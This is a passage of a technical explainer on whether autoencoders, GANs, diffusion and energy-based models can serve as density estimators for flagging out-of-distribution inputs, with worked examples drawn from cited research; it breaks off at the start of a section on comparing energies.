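# Generative models as density estimators: what autoencoders, energy-based models and generative adversarial networks can say about unfamiliar inputs

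## Density estimation as a safety check, and the two classes of generative model

A generative model is a machine-learning model that learns how its training data are distributed. Depending on its design, it can produce new samples that resemble the data, score any input by how common such inputs were, or do both. Statisticians were fitting distributions to data, which they call density estimation, long before deep learning. Density estimation is appealing as a safety check because a model of ordinary inputs should be able to flag an unusual one before another system acts on it.

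That other system is often a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. An ordinary classifier cannot decline to answer. Its last step, the softmax, turns its raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one across the listed classes, so a network trained on cats and dogs has to split all its confidence between "cat" and "dog" even when the picture shows an airplane. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the airplane happens to have some feature that separates cats from dogs, the network gives its wrong answer with high confidence.

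*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes a network that was trained on handwritten digits and then shown pictures of clothing. Its uncertainty was very low for some of the clothes and high for some of the digits. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht et al., 2021), a survey of safety methods by researchers from car makers, suppliers and research institutes, treats detecting unfamiliar inputs as extremely important because no training set can realistically cover every situation a car will meet.

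### Densities, thresholds and error rates

A density is a function p(x) whose integral over a region gives the probability of that region. Its value at a single point is not a probability. Suppose the density of adult heights at 170 centimetres is 0.05 per centimetre. The probability that someone is exactly 170 centimetres tall is zero, but the probability that their height falls within the one-centimetre band around 170 is about 5%. The density's value also depends on the units. In metres, the same density is 5 per metre, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) make the same distinction for images, noting that a model's density must be integrated over some region to give a probability.

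An in-distribution input comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. An input can be rare without being OOD. In a data set of human heights, a person of 2.10 metres is rare but in-distribution, whereas a giraffe is OOD. Li and colleagues also distinguish semantic shifts, where the input belongs to a class the classifier never saw, from covariate shifts, where the input looks different but still belongs to a known class, as when cartoons replace photographs. A classifier cannot correctly label an input from a new class, but it may well label a cartoon of a known class correctly.

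To use a model as a safety check, an engineer computes an OOD score for each input, such as the negative logarithm of its density, and flags every input whose score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more OOD inputs but also flags more ordinary ones. Researchers usually show this trade-off by plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025, *Machine Learning*). Papers commonly report two summaries of this curve.

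The false-positive rate at 95% detection describes one point on the ROC curve. If a threshold flags 95 of 100 out-of-distribution (OOD) images and also flags 200 of 1,000 ordinary ones, the rate is 20%. Some papers swap the roles and set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary inputs. The AUROC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With ordinary scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 and OOD scores of 4, 5, 7 and 8, the OOD input scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.875.

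AUROC depends on the data sets as well as the method. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fitted a density to the internal features that a classifier computes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The method reached an AUROC of 0.869 against CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, and 0.731 with the two collections swapped.

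Neither summary accounts for how often OOD inputs occur. If one input in a thousand is OOD, then out of 100,000 inputs, the alarm with the 20% false-positive rate will flag 95 of the 100 OOD inputs and 19,980 in-distribution ones. Users might turn off an alarm with this many false positives, and the AUROC does not measure that risk.

Uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data and would remain even with unlimited data. For example, a photograph taken in the dark has wrong pixels however many photographs the network has seen. Epistemic uncertainty, the kind an alarm for unfamiliar inputs is meant to detect, comes from too little training data and shrinks with more. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates it with a network fitted to a sine wave between −π and π. Outside that interval the predictions go wrong, and a good uncertainty estimate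 widens.

### Bishop's proposal and what it takes for granted

Christopher Bishop proposed the density check in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), which had a conference version in September 1993. Bishop wrote that industry hesitated to use neural networks because it was hard to show that a trained network would remain reliable in routine use, and that novel inputs were an important potential source of errors. The paper relates the novelty of an input to the reliability of the network's output, and tests a numerical measure of novelty on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines that carry several fluids at once. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) took a similar approach in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, fitting a mixture of bell curves to a system's "normal" states and using a novelty threshold to detect epileptic seizures in a medical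 recording.

The safety check fits a density p(x) to the training inputs, ignoring their labels, and treats the classifier's prediction as untrustworthy wherever p(x) is low. As Nalisnick and colleagues restate the reasoning, the classifier was probably trained on too few examples in such a region to make a reliable decision there.

Why is the classifier's own confidence not enough? The algebra in Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, gives a neat answer. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of class C given input x is

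P(C | x) = p(x | C) P(C) / p(x).

Dividing by p(x) removes all information about how common x is. Suppose two equally frequent classes lie on a line, with bell-shaped densities of standard deviation 1 centred at +1 and −1. By Bishop's formula, the probability of the first class is 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)). At x = 0, halfway between the centres, this probability is 0.5 and the density of inputs is 0.24. At x = 10, the probability is 0.999999998 and the density is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. The classifier therefore gives its most confident answers where there are practically no data, even though it calculates the probabilities correctly. Bishop also describes the reject option, a rule that hands an input to a human expert when the largest class probability falls below a threshold. This rule would send x = 0 to the expert and accept x = 10. The density check would accept x = 0 and flag x = 10, so the two complement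 each other.

Checking for low density works only if the troublesome inputs have low density, and fitting p(x) does not guarantee that they do. Järve and colleagues spell out when flagging low-density inputs is the right rule. Let P_I be the density of in-distribution inputs and P_O the density of OOD inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the ratio P_O(x) / P_I(x) is the best possible score, because no other score catches more OOD inputs at any given false-positive rate. If OOD inputs are spread evenly over the input space, P_O is constant, and ranking inputs by the ratio is the same as ranking them by low P_I. Bishop had already used this assumption to justify a threshold on density. Järve and colleagues add that, under the same assumption, the density also gives the best attainable AUROC.

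The guarantee no longer holds if the OOD inputs are not evenly spread. Suppose ordinary inputs follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs cluster around zero with standard deviation 0.1. Nearly all the OOD inputs then sit near the peak of the ordinary density. The density score has an AUROC of about 0.06, far worse than guessing, even though the density is known exactly. Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar problem in image models that give higher density to some unfamiliar images than to their own training data.

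The assumption that unfamiliar inputs are evenly spread also favours one threshold rule over the others. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe the common practice of setting the threshold so that the accepted region holds, say, 95% of the probability, and observe that infinitely many regions do so. For a bell curve, one could keep the middle, or keep everything except a thin slice at the centre. Keeping the points of highest density gives the region with the smallest volume, which accepts the fewest unfamiliar inputs if they are scattered evenly. But whether they are scattered evenly depends on the coordinates, and no natural set of coordinates is known for images. Järve and colleagues hypothesise that some change of representation always makes the assumption true, and leave the matter to future work. Finding that representation would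 seem to require knowing beforehand what the unfamiliar inputs will be, and this information isn't available.

A threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs fixes the false-positive rate at 5%, but the detection rate still depends entirely on which unfamiliar inputs the model receives.

The check also assumes that the fitted density is reliable far from the training data. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) questions why someone who distrusts a deep classifier on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs should trust a deep density model there, since both rest on the same kind of network. Training usually maximises the density at the training points, and many different densities fit those points about equally well while disagreeing elsewhere. Requiring the density to integrate to one does not prevent it from being high in an empty region. A model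 could put a tall, narrow spike there containing a millionth of the total probability, and its training score would barely change.

Bishop's question was also about whether outputs are reliable, which is different from whether inputs are novel. The classifier may label the cartoon cat correctly even though the image is novel, and it will be wrong half the time on a familiar kind of input that falls halfway between two classes. A score can detect OOD inputs well but predict mistakes poorly, or the reverse, so the two abilities need separate tests.

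### The two-class scheme

Bishop's proposal does not specify which model should estimate p(x). Houben and colleagues discuss generative models in their chapter on uncertainty, using as their worked example the probabilistic U-Net, which produces several plausible outlines of the objects in an image. Following Oussidi and Elhassouny (2018), they divide deep generative models into two classes.

Cost-function-based models are those defined by the loss that training minimises. The survey lists autoencoders, which compress an input and rebuild it; generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator makes samples and a discriminator tries to tell them from real data; and deep belief networks, an older design that stacks several simple networks. Energy-based models describe the data through an energy function E(x), low for realistic inputs and high for unrealistic ones, with density

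p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z.

Z is the partition function, the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all inputs. If there were only three possible inputs, with energies 0, 1 and 2, Z would be a sum, about 1.50, and the probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For images, Z is a sum over every possible image, which nobody can compute.

The scheme works as a first orientation because it separates models that start from a training procedure from models that start from a formula for the density. It is weak as a classification because the name of the first class also describes the second, since energy-based models have a cost function too. *Deep Generative Modelling* (Bond-Taylor, Leach and colleagues, 2021) gives this function as the average negative log density of the data. Gradient descent on it lowers the energy at real data points and raises it at samples drawn from the model.

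Deep belief networks are the clearest misfit. They are stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines, which are two-layer networks with an explicit energy function. Baghaei, Rahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Deep representation learning*, use nearly the same two classes, called "function-based" and "energy-based", and put deep belief networks in the second. The boundary between the classes is probably not firm, since two surveys with almost the same scheme put the same model in opposite classes.

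The energy-based class also has no clear boundary. Read strictly, it includes every model that has a density because, as Bond-Taylor and colleagues note, any probability density can be written in terms of an energy. If E(x) is set to −log p(x), then Z is 1. Even an ordinary classifier qualifies, since its raw class outputs can be combined into an energy for the input.

### Sorting models by the density they give

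Grouping generative models by what they can compute for a given input is more useful for a safety check. Some can compute the exact density, some a lower bound on it, some a density without its normalising constant, and some no density at all. The table compares this grouping with the two-class scheme.

| Model | How it works | Density it gives | Place in the two-class scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | Maps data to a simple distribution through an invertible network and corrects for the stretching | Exact | Not listed |
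| Autoregressive model | Predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities | Exact | Not listed |
| Variational autoencoder | Compresses each input to a distribution over codes and rebuilds it | Lower bound | Cost-function-based |
| Diffusion model | Learns to remove noise from data, step by step | Lower bound, or exact up to numerical error by solving a differential equation | Not listed; Bond-Taylor and colleagues treat it with energy-based models |
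| Deep belief network | Stacks restricted Boltzmann machines | Lower bound | Cost-function-based for Houben and colleagues, energy-based for Baghaei and colleagues |
| Deep energy-based model | Computes an energy with a neural network | Unnormalised | Energy-based |
| Plain autoencoder | Compresses an input and rebuilds it | None | Cost-function-based |
| GAN | Trains a generator against a discriminator | None | Cost-function-based |

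A flow computes its own density exactly, but that density may be a poor match for the true one. Because the calculation is exact, approximation error can't be the reason when a flow's score fails. Nalisnick and colleagues concentrated on flows partly for this reason.

A lower bound understates the model's density by an amount that varies from input to input. In a variational autoencoder, this gap measures how badly the encoder approximates the ideal distribution over codes for that input. An unfamiliar image might therefore get a low bound because its density is low or because the encoder handles it poorly. Either effect could help flag the image, but a low bound alone doesn't show that the density is low. Small gaps also add up across an image. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, so a gap of a tenth of a bit per value means the true density is about 2³⁰⁷ times the bound.

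An unnormalised density leaves out the normalising constant Z. Because Z is the same for every input, omitting it shifts all the log densities by the same amount. This doesn't change the ranking of inputs or the AUROC, and an engineer can still set a threshold from the energies of held-out ordinary data. Not knowing Z does make training harder, because training then needs slow sampling from the model or some way around it. It also makes densities harder to compare between models.

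Bishop's proposal is hard to apply to GANs, which is easy to overlook because they generate images so well. Bond-Taylor and colleagues compare models on CIFAR-10 using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones (lower is better). StyleGAN2, a GAN, scores 2.42, and Glow, a normalizing flow, scores 45.99. Yet StyleGAN2 gives no density for an image, while Glow computes it exactly. Nalisnick and colleagues left GANs out of their experiments because evaluating a GAN's likelihood was still an open problem. Getting a warning from a GAN or a plain autoencoder means scoring something else, such as the discriminator's output or the error in the rebuilt image, and then asking how that quantity relates to p(x).

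## What autoencoders and generative adversarial networks reveal about density

The training objective of a generative model determines what its outputs measure. A network can rebuild an image accurately without estimating a density, but some objectives come close to providing one. A variational autoencoder computes a lower bound on log p(x), and a denoising model computes the slope of log p(x).

### Reconstruction error

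An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder compresses an input x into a code, which usually contains far fewer numbers than x, and the decoder turns the code back into an output x̂ of the same size as x. Training adjusts both halves to make the reconstruction error as small as possible over the training data:

‖x − x̂‖² = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)².

Engineers often use an autoencoder's reconstruction error as an OOD score. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) points out that they are then assuming an autoencoder trained on ordinary inputs will rebuild unusual ones less accurately. The loss doesn't guarantee this, because it is computed only on training inputs and places no direct limit on how accurately the network rebuilds anything else.

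Suppose the training points lie close to (1, 1) on the line y = x, and the code is a single number. The best linear autoencoder moves every point to the nearest point on that line. It moves (1.5, 0.5) to (1, 1), with a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and leaves (100, 100) where it is, with an error of zero. By reconstruction error, (100, 100) is therefore the more ordinary point, even though it is 140 units from (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5) is only 0.7 units away.

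The error measures how far a point is from the line but not where along the line it falls, so it is a poor stand-in for a density. It also can't be converted into a density in the usual way, by treating it as an energy and dividing exp(−error) by its integral over the whole plane. That integral is infinite because exp(−error) equals 1 all the way along an infinitely long line.

Bouman and Heskes prove the general version. A linear autoencoder with d numbers in its code exactly reconstructs every point on a flat d-dimensional surface. This surface extends infinitely, so it contains points arbitrarily far from all the training data that still have zero error. Real data are noisy and lie slightly off the surface, so these faraway points get better scores than the training data.

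Most autoencoders are non-linear, but many are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Far enough beyond the data, moving farther out no longer switches any units on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one and the same failure can return. Bouman and Heskes trained a small ReLU autoencoder on 100 points from a single bell-shaped cluster. Well outside the cluster, they found an area that the network reconstructed almost perfectly, with lower errors than in much of the area the data occupied. Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, removed this problem for one cluster, but with two clusters they left a band of low error in the empty space between the clusters.

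The same thing can happen with images. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. They then decoded a grid of codes and ran each image back through the autoencoder. One code, away from those of the training images, produced a shape that wasn't recognisably any of the three digits. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. A two-number code leaves the network little room to copy its input, so oversized codes, which some researchers blame for failures like this, are an unlikely cause here.

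This image came from a deliberate search, so the experiment shows that blind spots exist but not how often a deployed system would encounter one. Whether blind spots appeared also depended on the choice of digits, the random starting weights and the number of training passes through the data. Bouman and Heskes therefore recommend searching each trained autoencoder for blind spots before relying on it.

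### The evidence lower bound

A variational autoencoder replaces the single code and the single output with probability distributions. It assumes that a code z comes from a simple prior distribution p(z), usually a standard bell curve, and that the decoder then gives a distribution p(x | z) over inputs. Together these define a density:

p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz.

When the decoder is a neural network, nobody can compute this integral exactly. The posterior p(z | x), which is the distribution over the codes that could have produced x, can't be computed exactly either, because that requires p(x). Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, get around both problems by training an encoder to output an approximation of the posterior, q(z | x).

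The lower bound follows from Bayes' theorem, by which p(x) = p(x, z) / p(z | x) for every code z. Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting log q(z | x), and averaging over codes drawn from q gives

log p(x) = E_q[log p(x, z) − log q(z | x)] + E_q[log q(z | x) − log p(z | x)].

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. Dropping it leaves a quantity that can't exceed log p(x), the evidence lower bound. Splitting p(x, z) into p(x | z) p(z) puts the bound in its usual form:

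ELBO(x) = E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term, which Kingma and Welling call an expected negative reconstruction error, measures how well codes from the encoder reproduce the input. If the decoder adds Gaussian noise with fixed variance, this term is the earlier squared error averaged over codes, rescaled and shifted by a constant. The second term is a regulariser that lowers the bound when the encoder's distribution differs from the prior.

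With the regulariser, the bound is low at the point (100, 100) from the linear example. A linear decoder could reproduce that point only from a code far outside the prior, which would make the regulariser very large. If the encoder instead produced a code typical of the prior, the reconstruction would be poor. The bound has to be low because it cannot exceed log p(x), which is very low there.

The gap between log p(x) and its lower bound depends on the encoder. Suppose there are two possible codes, equally likely under the prior, and the decoder gives some input a density of 0.08 under one code and 0.02 under the other. Then p(x) is 0.05 whatever the encoder outputs, and the true posterior is 80% for the first code and 20% for the second. An encoder that outputs these percentages gives a bound of log 0.05. One that outputs 50% for each gives log 0.04, and one that swaps the correct percentages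 gives about log 0.022.

Training encourages the encoder to match the posterior only for training inputs. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) describes an ideal case in which the bound equals log p(x) for inputs from the data distribution, but this result doesn't cover other inputs.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the gap into two parts. The approximation gap arises because the encoder can only output distributions of a certain shape, usually a bell curve, and the true posterior may have another shape. The amortization gap arises because one network has to handle every input, so the distribution it outputs for a particular input may not be the best one available. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) separates out a third part, which remains when training stops before the encoder reaches its best performance.

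Cremer and colleagues measured the gaps on training images in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. For handwritten digits, the approximation gap was 1.43 nats and the amortization gap was 1.34. For a simplified version of CIFAR-10, the approximation gap was 14.75 nats and the amortization gap was 37.47, a total of about 52 nats, so the bound understated the density by a factor of roughly 5 × 10²². *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) also describes the amortization gap as often the larger of the two.

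A constant gap between the bound and log p(x) would leave the ranking of inputs unchanged, but Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, found that the gap varies even between training and test images from the same collection. They used a bound that averages over many codes and is tighter than the ELBO, and compared it with a more accurate estimate of log p(x). For handwritten digits, the bound was too low by at least 33 nats on training images and at least 165 on test images. They suggest that the encoder had overfitted the training data. The gap could plausibly be wider still for unfamiliar images, but not necessarily, since an encoder might handle a plain, simple image well.

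*Likelihood Regret* (2020) turns this variation into an OOD score. The method keeps the decoder fixed, searches for the distribution over codes that gives the highest bound for a single input, and records how much the bound rises, which is the amortization gap of Cremer and colleagues for that input. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains the reasoning, which is that the trained model should already be close to its best on familiar inputs but not on OOD ones.

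Closing the gap wouldn't solve every problem. *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* (2023) points out that the average bound can be higher on an unfamiliar data set than on the training set if the unfamiliar data have lower entropy (roughly, if they vary less). The average log density of any data set can't exceed minus its entropy, so the maximum is higher for less varied data.

### Denoising and the slope of the density

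A denoising autoencoder learns to recover a clean input from a copy with random noise added. A diffusion model does the same at many noise levels. Tweedie's formula relates both exactly to the density.

Let y be a clean input x plus bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ, and let p_σ(y) be the density of the noisy inputs. A denoiser trained on squared error does best by outputting the average of all the clean inputs that could have produced y, written E[x | y]. The noisy density is

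p_σ(y) = ∫ p(x) N(y; x, σ²) dx,

where N is the bell curve of the noise around x. Differentiating N with respect to y multiplies it by (x − y) / σ². Differentiating both sides and dividing by p_σ(y) therefore gives (E[x | y] − y) / σ² on the right and the slope of log p_σ(y) on the left. Rearranged, this is Tweedie's formula:

E[x | y] = y + σ² ∇ log p_σ(y).

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase. The denoiser therefore moves its input towards more common values. For example, suppose clean inputs follow a bell curve around 0 with variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.25. The noisy inputs then have variance 1.25, and the slope of their log density at y = 2 is −2 / 1.25 = −1.6. The best denoiser outputs 2 − 0.25 × 1.6 = 1.6.

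Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved a related result for denoising autoencoders. As the noise shrinks, the autoencoder's correction (its output minus its input), divided by the noise variance σ², approaches the slope of log p(x). They observe that this contradicts earlier work that treated reconstruction error as an energy function, because an energy tracks the value of the log density rather than its slope. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) concludes that the reconstruction error is small wherever the slope is small.

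The slope is small at the bottom of a valley as well as at a peak. Suppose the data form two equally common clusters on a line, with bell-shaped densities of standard deviation 1 centred at −3 and +3. At 0, halfway between them, the density is only 0.004, but the slope is zero, so the denoiser returns the point unchanged. At 2, the density is 0.12, but the slope of the log density is about 1, so the denoiser corrects the point. Using the size of the correction as an OOD score would therefore flag 2 before 0, although inputs near 2 are about 27 times as common as those near 0. For this reason, *Representation Learning* (2012) warns against equating low reconstruction error with high probability.

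Adding up the slopes along a path from one input to another gives the difference between their log densities, and Alain and Bengio use estimates of such differences to draw samples from an autoencoder. But the path may cross regions where the network had little training data, and errors there carry through to the total. Diffusion models reduce this problem by training at many noise levels. As Bond-Taylor and colleagues explain, noisy versions of the data can then cover the whole space.

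For a diffusion model that shrinks the clean input by a factor α before adding noise of standard deviation β, the formula becomes (y + β² ∇ log p(y)) / α, where p is now the density of inputs at that noise level. A common OOD score adds noise to a test input, runs the denoiser and measures how far the output is from the original. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) shows why this score can rank inputs in the wrong order even with a perfect denoiser. It splits the difference in average error between OOD and ordinary inputs into two terms. The first is never negative and grows as the slopes of the two noisy densities diverge. The second compares how hard the two kinds of input are to denoise, and is negative when the OOD inputs are easier.

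This happens in the earlier example of two bell curves around zero, where ordinary inputs have standard deviation 1 and OOD inputs 0.1. If the noise has standard deviation 1, the best denoiser for the ordinary inputs halves its input. Its average squared error is 0.50 on ordinary inputs and 0.25 on OOD ones. The mismatch in slopes adds 0.24 to the OOD error, but the lowest achievable error is 0.49 lower for OOD inputs than for ordinary ones. Javid and colleagues supplement the reconstruction error with a measure of how strongly the network's internal features respond to small changes in the input.

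### What a GAN's discriminator computes

In a GAN, the generator G turns random numbers z, again called a latent code, into a sample G(z). The discriminator D outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that an input is real and did not come from the generator. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up the contest between the two networks as

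min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where the first average runs over real data and the second over random codes. The discriminator raises the total by giving high values to real inputs and low values to generated ones. The generator lowers it by producing samples that the discriminator takes for real.

Let p_data be the density of the real data and p_g the density of the generator's samples. For a fixed generator, the contribution of a single point x to the total is

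p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)).

Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p_data / D = p_g / (1 − D), and so the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

If the density of real data at some point is 0.3 and that of generated data is 0.1, D* is 0.75. It is also 0.75 if the densities are 0.003 and 0.001. The output shows that real data are three times as dense as generated data at that point, but not whether inputs of that kind are common or rare.

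Knowing p_g would be enough to calculate p_data, which equals p_g × D* / (1 − D*), or 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 in the first case. Noise-contrastive estimation, an older technique, allows this calculation because it compares real data with noise from a fixed distribution whose density is known. A GAN's generator produces samples without giving their density, so the ratio can't be converted into a data density. Some researchers instead treat the discriminator as part of an energy-based model.

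The ratio becomes less informative as the generator improves. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with the best discriminator, the objective equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_data and p_g, which measures how much they differ and is zero only when they are equal. At the ideal solution, the two densities are equal, so D* is 1/2 for every real input, however common or rare. Real training stops short of this point, so the discriminator's outputs reflect the generator's remaining faults, such as unnatural textures, which may have little to do with how common an input is.

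When an input resembles neither the real nor the generated data, both densities are zero at that point, so the discriminator's output there doesn't affect the objective. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator doesn't need to be defined outside the regions that real and generated data occupy. A discriminator for faces might give an X-ray 0.02 or 0.98, and the training objective would be the same either way. Many of the inputs that a safety check is supposed to catch are of this kind.

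### Mode collapse

Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator might map many codes to the same output if it trained too long without updates to the discriminator. They called this "the Helvetica scenario", but researchers now call it mode collapse. A mode is a peak in the density, or more loosely a kind of input, and a collapsed generator produces only some of the kinds in the training data.

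Suppose half the training images show cats and half show dogs, and the generator has learned to produce cats perfectly but never produces a dog. For any cat image, p_g is twice p_data, because the generator puts all its probability on cats. The best discriminator therefore outputs 1/3 for every cat and 1 for every dog. Someone who took a low output as a sign that an input is unfamiliar would flag the cats, although cats and dogs are equally common in the training data. Someone who used a score based on the generator would wrongly flag the dogs instead.

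In theory, a perfect discriminator would detect the missing dogs and push the generator to produce them. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) cites an earlier theoretical result that real discriminators may be too small for this. Training can come very close to its optimum even though the generator produces only a limited number of distinct images, and that number is roughly proportional to the size of the discriminator.

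Arora and Zhang tested whether this happens in practice using the birthday paradox. In a room of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, and in general duplicates become likely once a sample is about as large as the square root of the number of possibilities. The researchers generated batches of faces, had a computer pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those pairs by eye. A batch of about 400 faces from DCGAN, an early GAN for images, had at least an even chance of containing a duplicate. This suggests that the model could produce fewer than 400², or 160,000, distinct faces, although its training set contained more than 200,000 images.

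The duplicated faces weren't copies of training images, so the problem was a lack of variety, not memorisation. Another design, trained with an encoder alongside the generator, needed batches of about 1,000 before duplicates appeared, which suggests it could produce around a million distinct faces. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, duplicates appeared in batches of 500 for aeroplanes but only 50 for cars. Arora and Zhang acknowledge that a generator would also fail the test if it produced one image very often and a vast number of others rarely, though its density would be wrong too.

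### GAN inversion

A plain GAN has no encoder, so it can't rebuild an input directly. GAN inversion searches for the latent code whose output is closest to the input and uses the remaining mismatch as the score:

score(x) = min over z of ‖G(z) − x‖.

The search uses gradient descent, changing the code a little at a time to reduce the mismatch while the generator stays fixed. AnoGAN, a method from medical imaging, bases its score on this kind of search. *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (Friedman and Weiss, 2024) describes a thorough version that generates about 500 images, starts from the code of the one nearest to the input, and takes 500 to 750 steps. The whole procedure is run about four times for each input, and the best result is kept.

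The score has much the same weakness as an autoencoder's reconstruction error. It measures how far an input is from the nearest image the generator can produce, not how often the generator would produce that image. Suppose G(z) = (1 + z, 1 + z), with z drawn from a standard bell curve. The code z = 99 reproduces the point (100, 100) exactly, so the mismatch is zero, although that code would practically never be drawn. Limiting the search to plausible codes would help in this example. But even with that limit, two inputs can get the same score although many codes produce images close to one and few produce images close to the other.

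A large mismatch might also mean only that the search failed. Friedman and Weiss checked this by inverting images that the GAN itself had generated, for which a perfect code is known to exist. The search usually found a nearly identical image. For real training images, the error was about ten times as large. Inverting training photographs of birds produced realistic but different birds. With a GAN trained only on herons, many photographs of sports cars had about the same error as photographs of herons. The search reproduced the background and left out the car.

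### Estimates of a GAN's likelihood

Inversion avoids the question of what density a GAN gives to an image. A generator that turns 50 random numbers into an image of 784 pixels can reach only a thin surface within the space of possible images. As Wu and colleagues explain, the density at any particular point can then be either infinite or exactly zero. To get a finite number, researchers assume that the generator's output has a little bell-shaped noise added to every pixel:

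p(x) = ∫ N(x; G(z), σ²) p(z) dz.

Goodfellow and colleagues estimated the generator's density by drawing samples from it, placing a bell curve on each one, and averaging the heights of the curves at a test image. With this method, called a Parzen window or kernel density estimate, their GAN scored 225 on handwritten digits, compared with 138 for a deep belief network. They cautioned that the method works poorly in high dimensions. Very few samples land close to a given test image, so the average misses most of the density.

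Wu and colleagues used annealed importance sampling instead. It starts with random codes and moves them in thousands of small steps towards codes that reproduce the test image. It updates a weight at each step, and the average of the final weights estimates p(x). They tested the method on images generated by the models, for which they could calculate upper and lower bounds on the log density. The bounds were about 10 nats apart for the larger GAN and less than 2 nats apart for the other models. The table shows the average log densities, in nats, for 1,000 test images of handwritten digits. The values are positive because a density can exceed 1.

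| Model | Kernel density estimate | Annealed importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder, 10 code values | 409 | 705 |
| Variational autoencoder, 50 code values | 351 | 991 |
| GAN, 10 code values | 260 | 329 |
| GAN, 50 code values | 300 | 627 |

The older method ranked the larger variational autoencoder below the smaller one, but the better estimate put it almost 300 nats ahead. Looking at samples was no more reliable. Wu and colleagues couldn't see a difference in quality between the two GANs, even though the models' log densities also differed by almost 300 nats.

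Both GANs scored far below the variational autoencoders of the same size. The larger GAN did about as well on test images as on training images (627 against 648), so memorisation wasn't the cause. Its mix of digits was badly skewed, with 37 ones and a single two among 100 samples. But producing a digit ten times too rarely lowers the score by only log 10, or about 2.3 nats, for each image of that digit, and the larger GAN was 364 nats behind. When Wu and colleagues looked for codes that would reproduce particular images, the GANs failed even on some training images. This suggests that they had missed finer variations within the digits, such as unusual ways of writing a two.

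These numbers measure the GAN together with the assumed noise. The noise affects them greatly, since a variational autoencoder whose noise could vary from pixel to pixel scored at least 2,200 nats on the same kind of data. Wu and colleagues used the same simple form of noise for every model in the table, and found that a better choice of noise wouldn't close the gap between the GANs and the variational autoencoders.

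GANs have improved greatly since then, and Friedman and Weiss consider mode collapse in the old sense to be largely solved. But the density estimates for GANs are still poor. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL had an average log density of −7.27 bits per pixel value, against −3.35 for the normalizing flow Glow and −2.99 for a diffusion model. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 brightness levels would score −8. The assumed noise probably explains part of this gap, and Friedman and Weiss trust the estimates mainly for comparing one GAN with another.

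They also ran a check that doesn't depend on comparing different types of model. If a GAN had learned the right distribution, real training images would have about the same average log density as images from the GAN. In every GAN they tested this way, the average for training images fell outside the range they would expect for sets of generated images. A GAN trained only on birds gave higher densities to house numbers and blocks of plain colour than to new photographs of birds. Among the bird photographs, it gave higher densities to those with large flat areas and low contrast.

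## What energy-based models reveal about density

Autoencoders and GANs give quantities that stand in for a density. An energy-based model begins with a density and leaves only its normalising constant, the partition function, uncomputed:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx.

Any neural network that outputs a single number can serve as the energy E(x), as long as the normalizing constant Z is finite. How closely the trained energy follows the density of the data depends on how the training method avoids computing Z exactly.

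### Comparing inputs without Z

Dividing the densities of two inputs a and b under the same model cancels Z:

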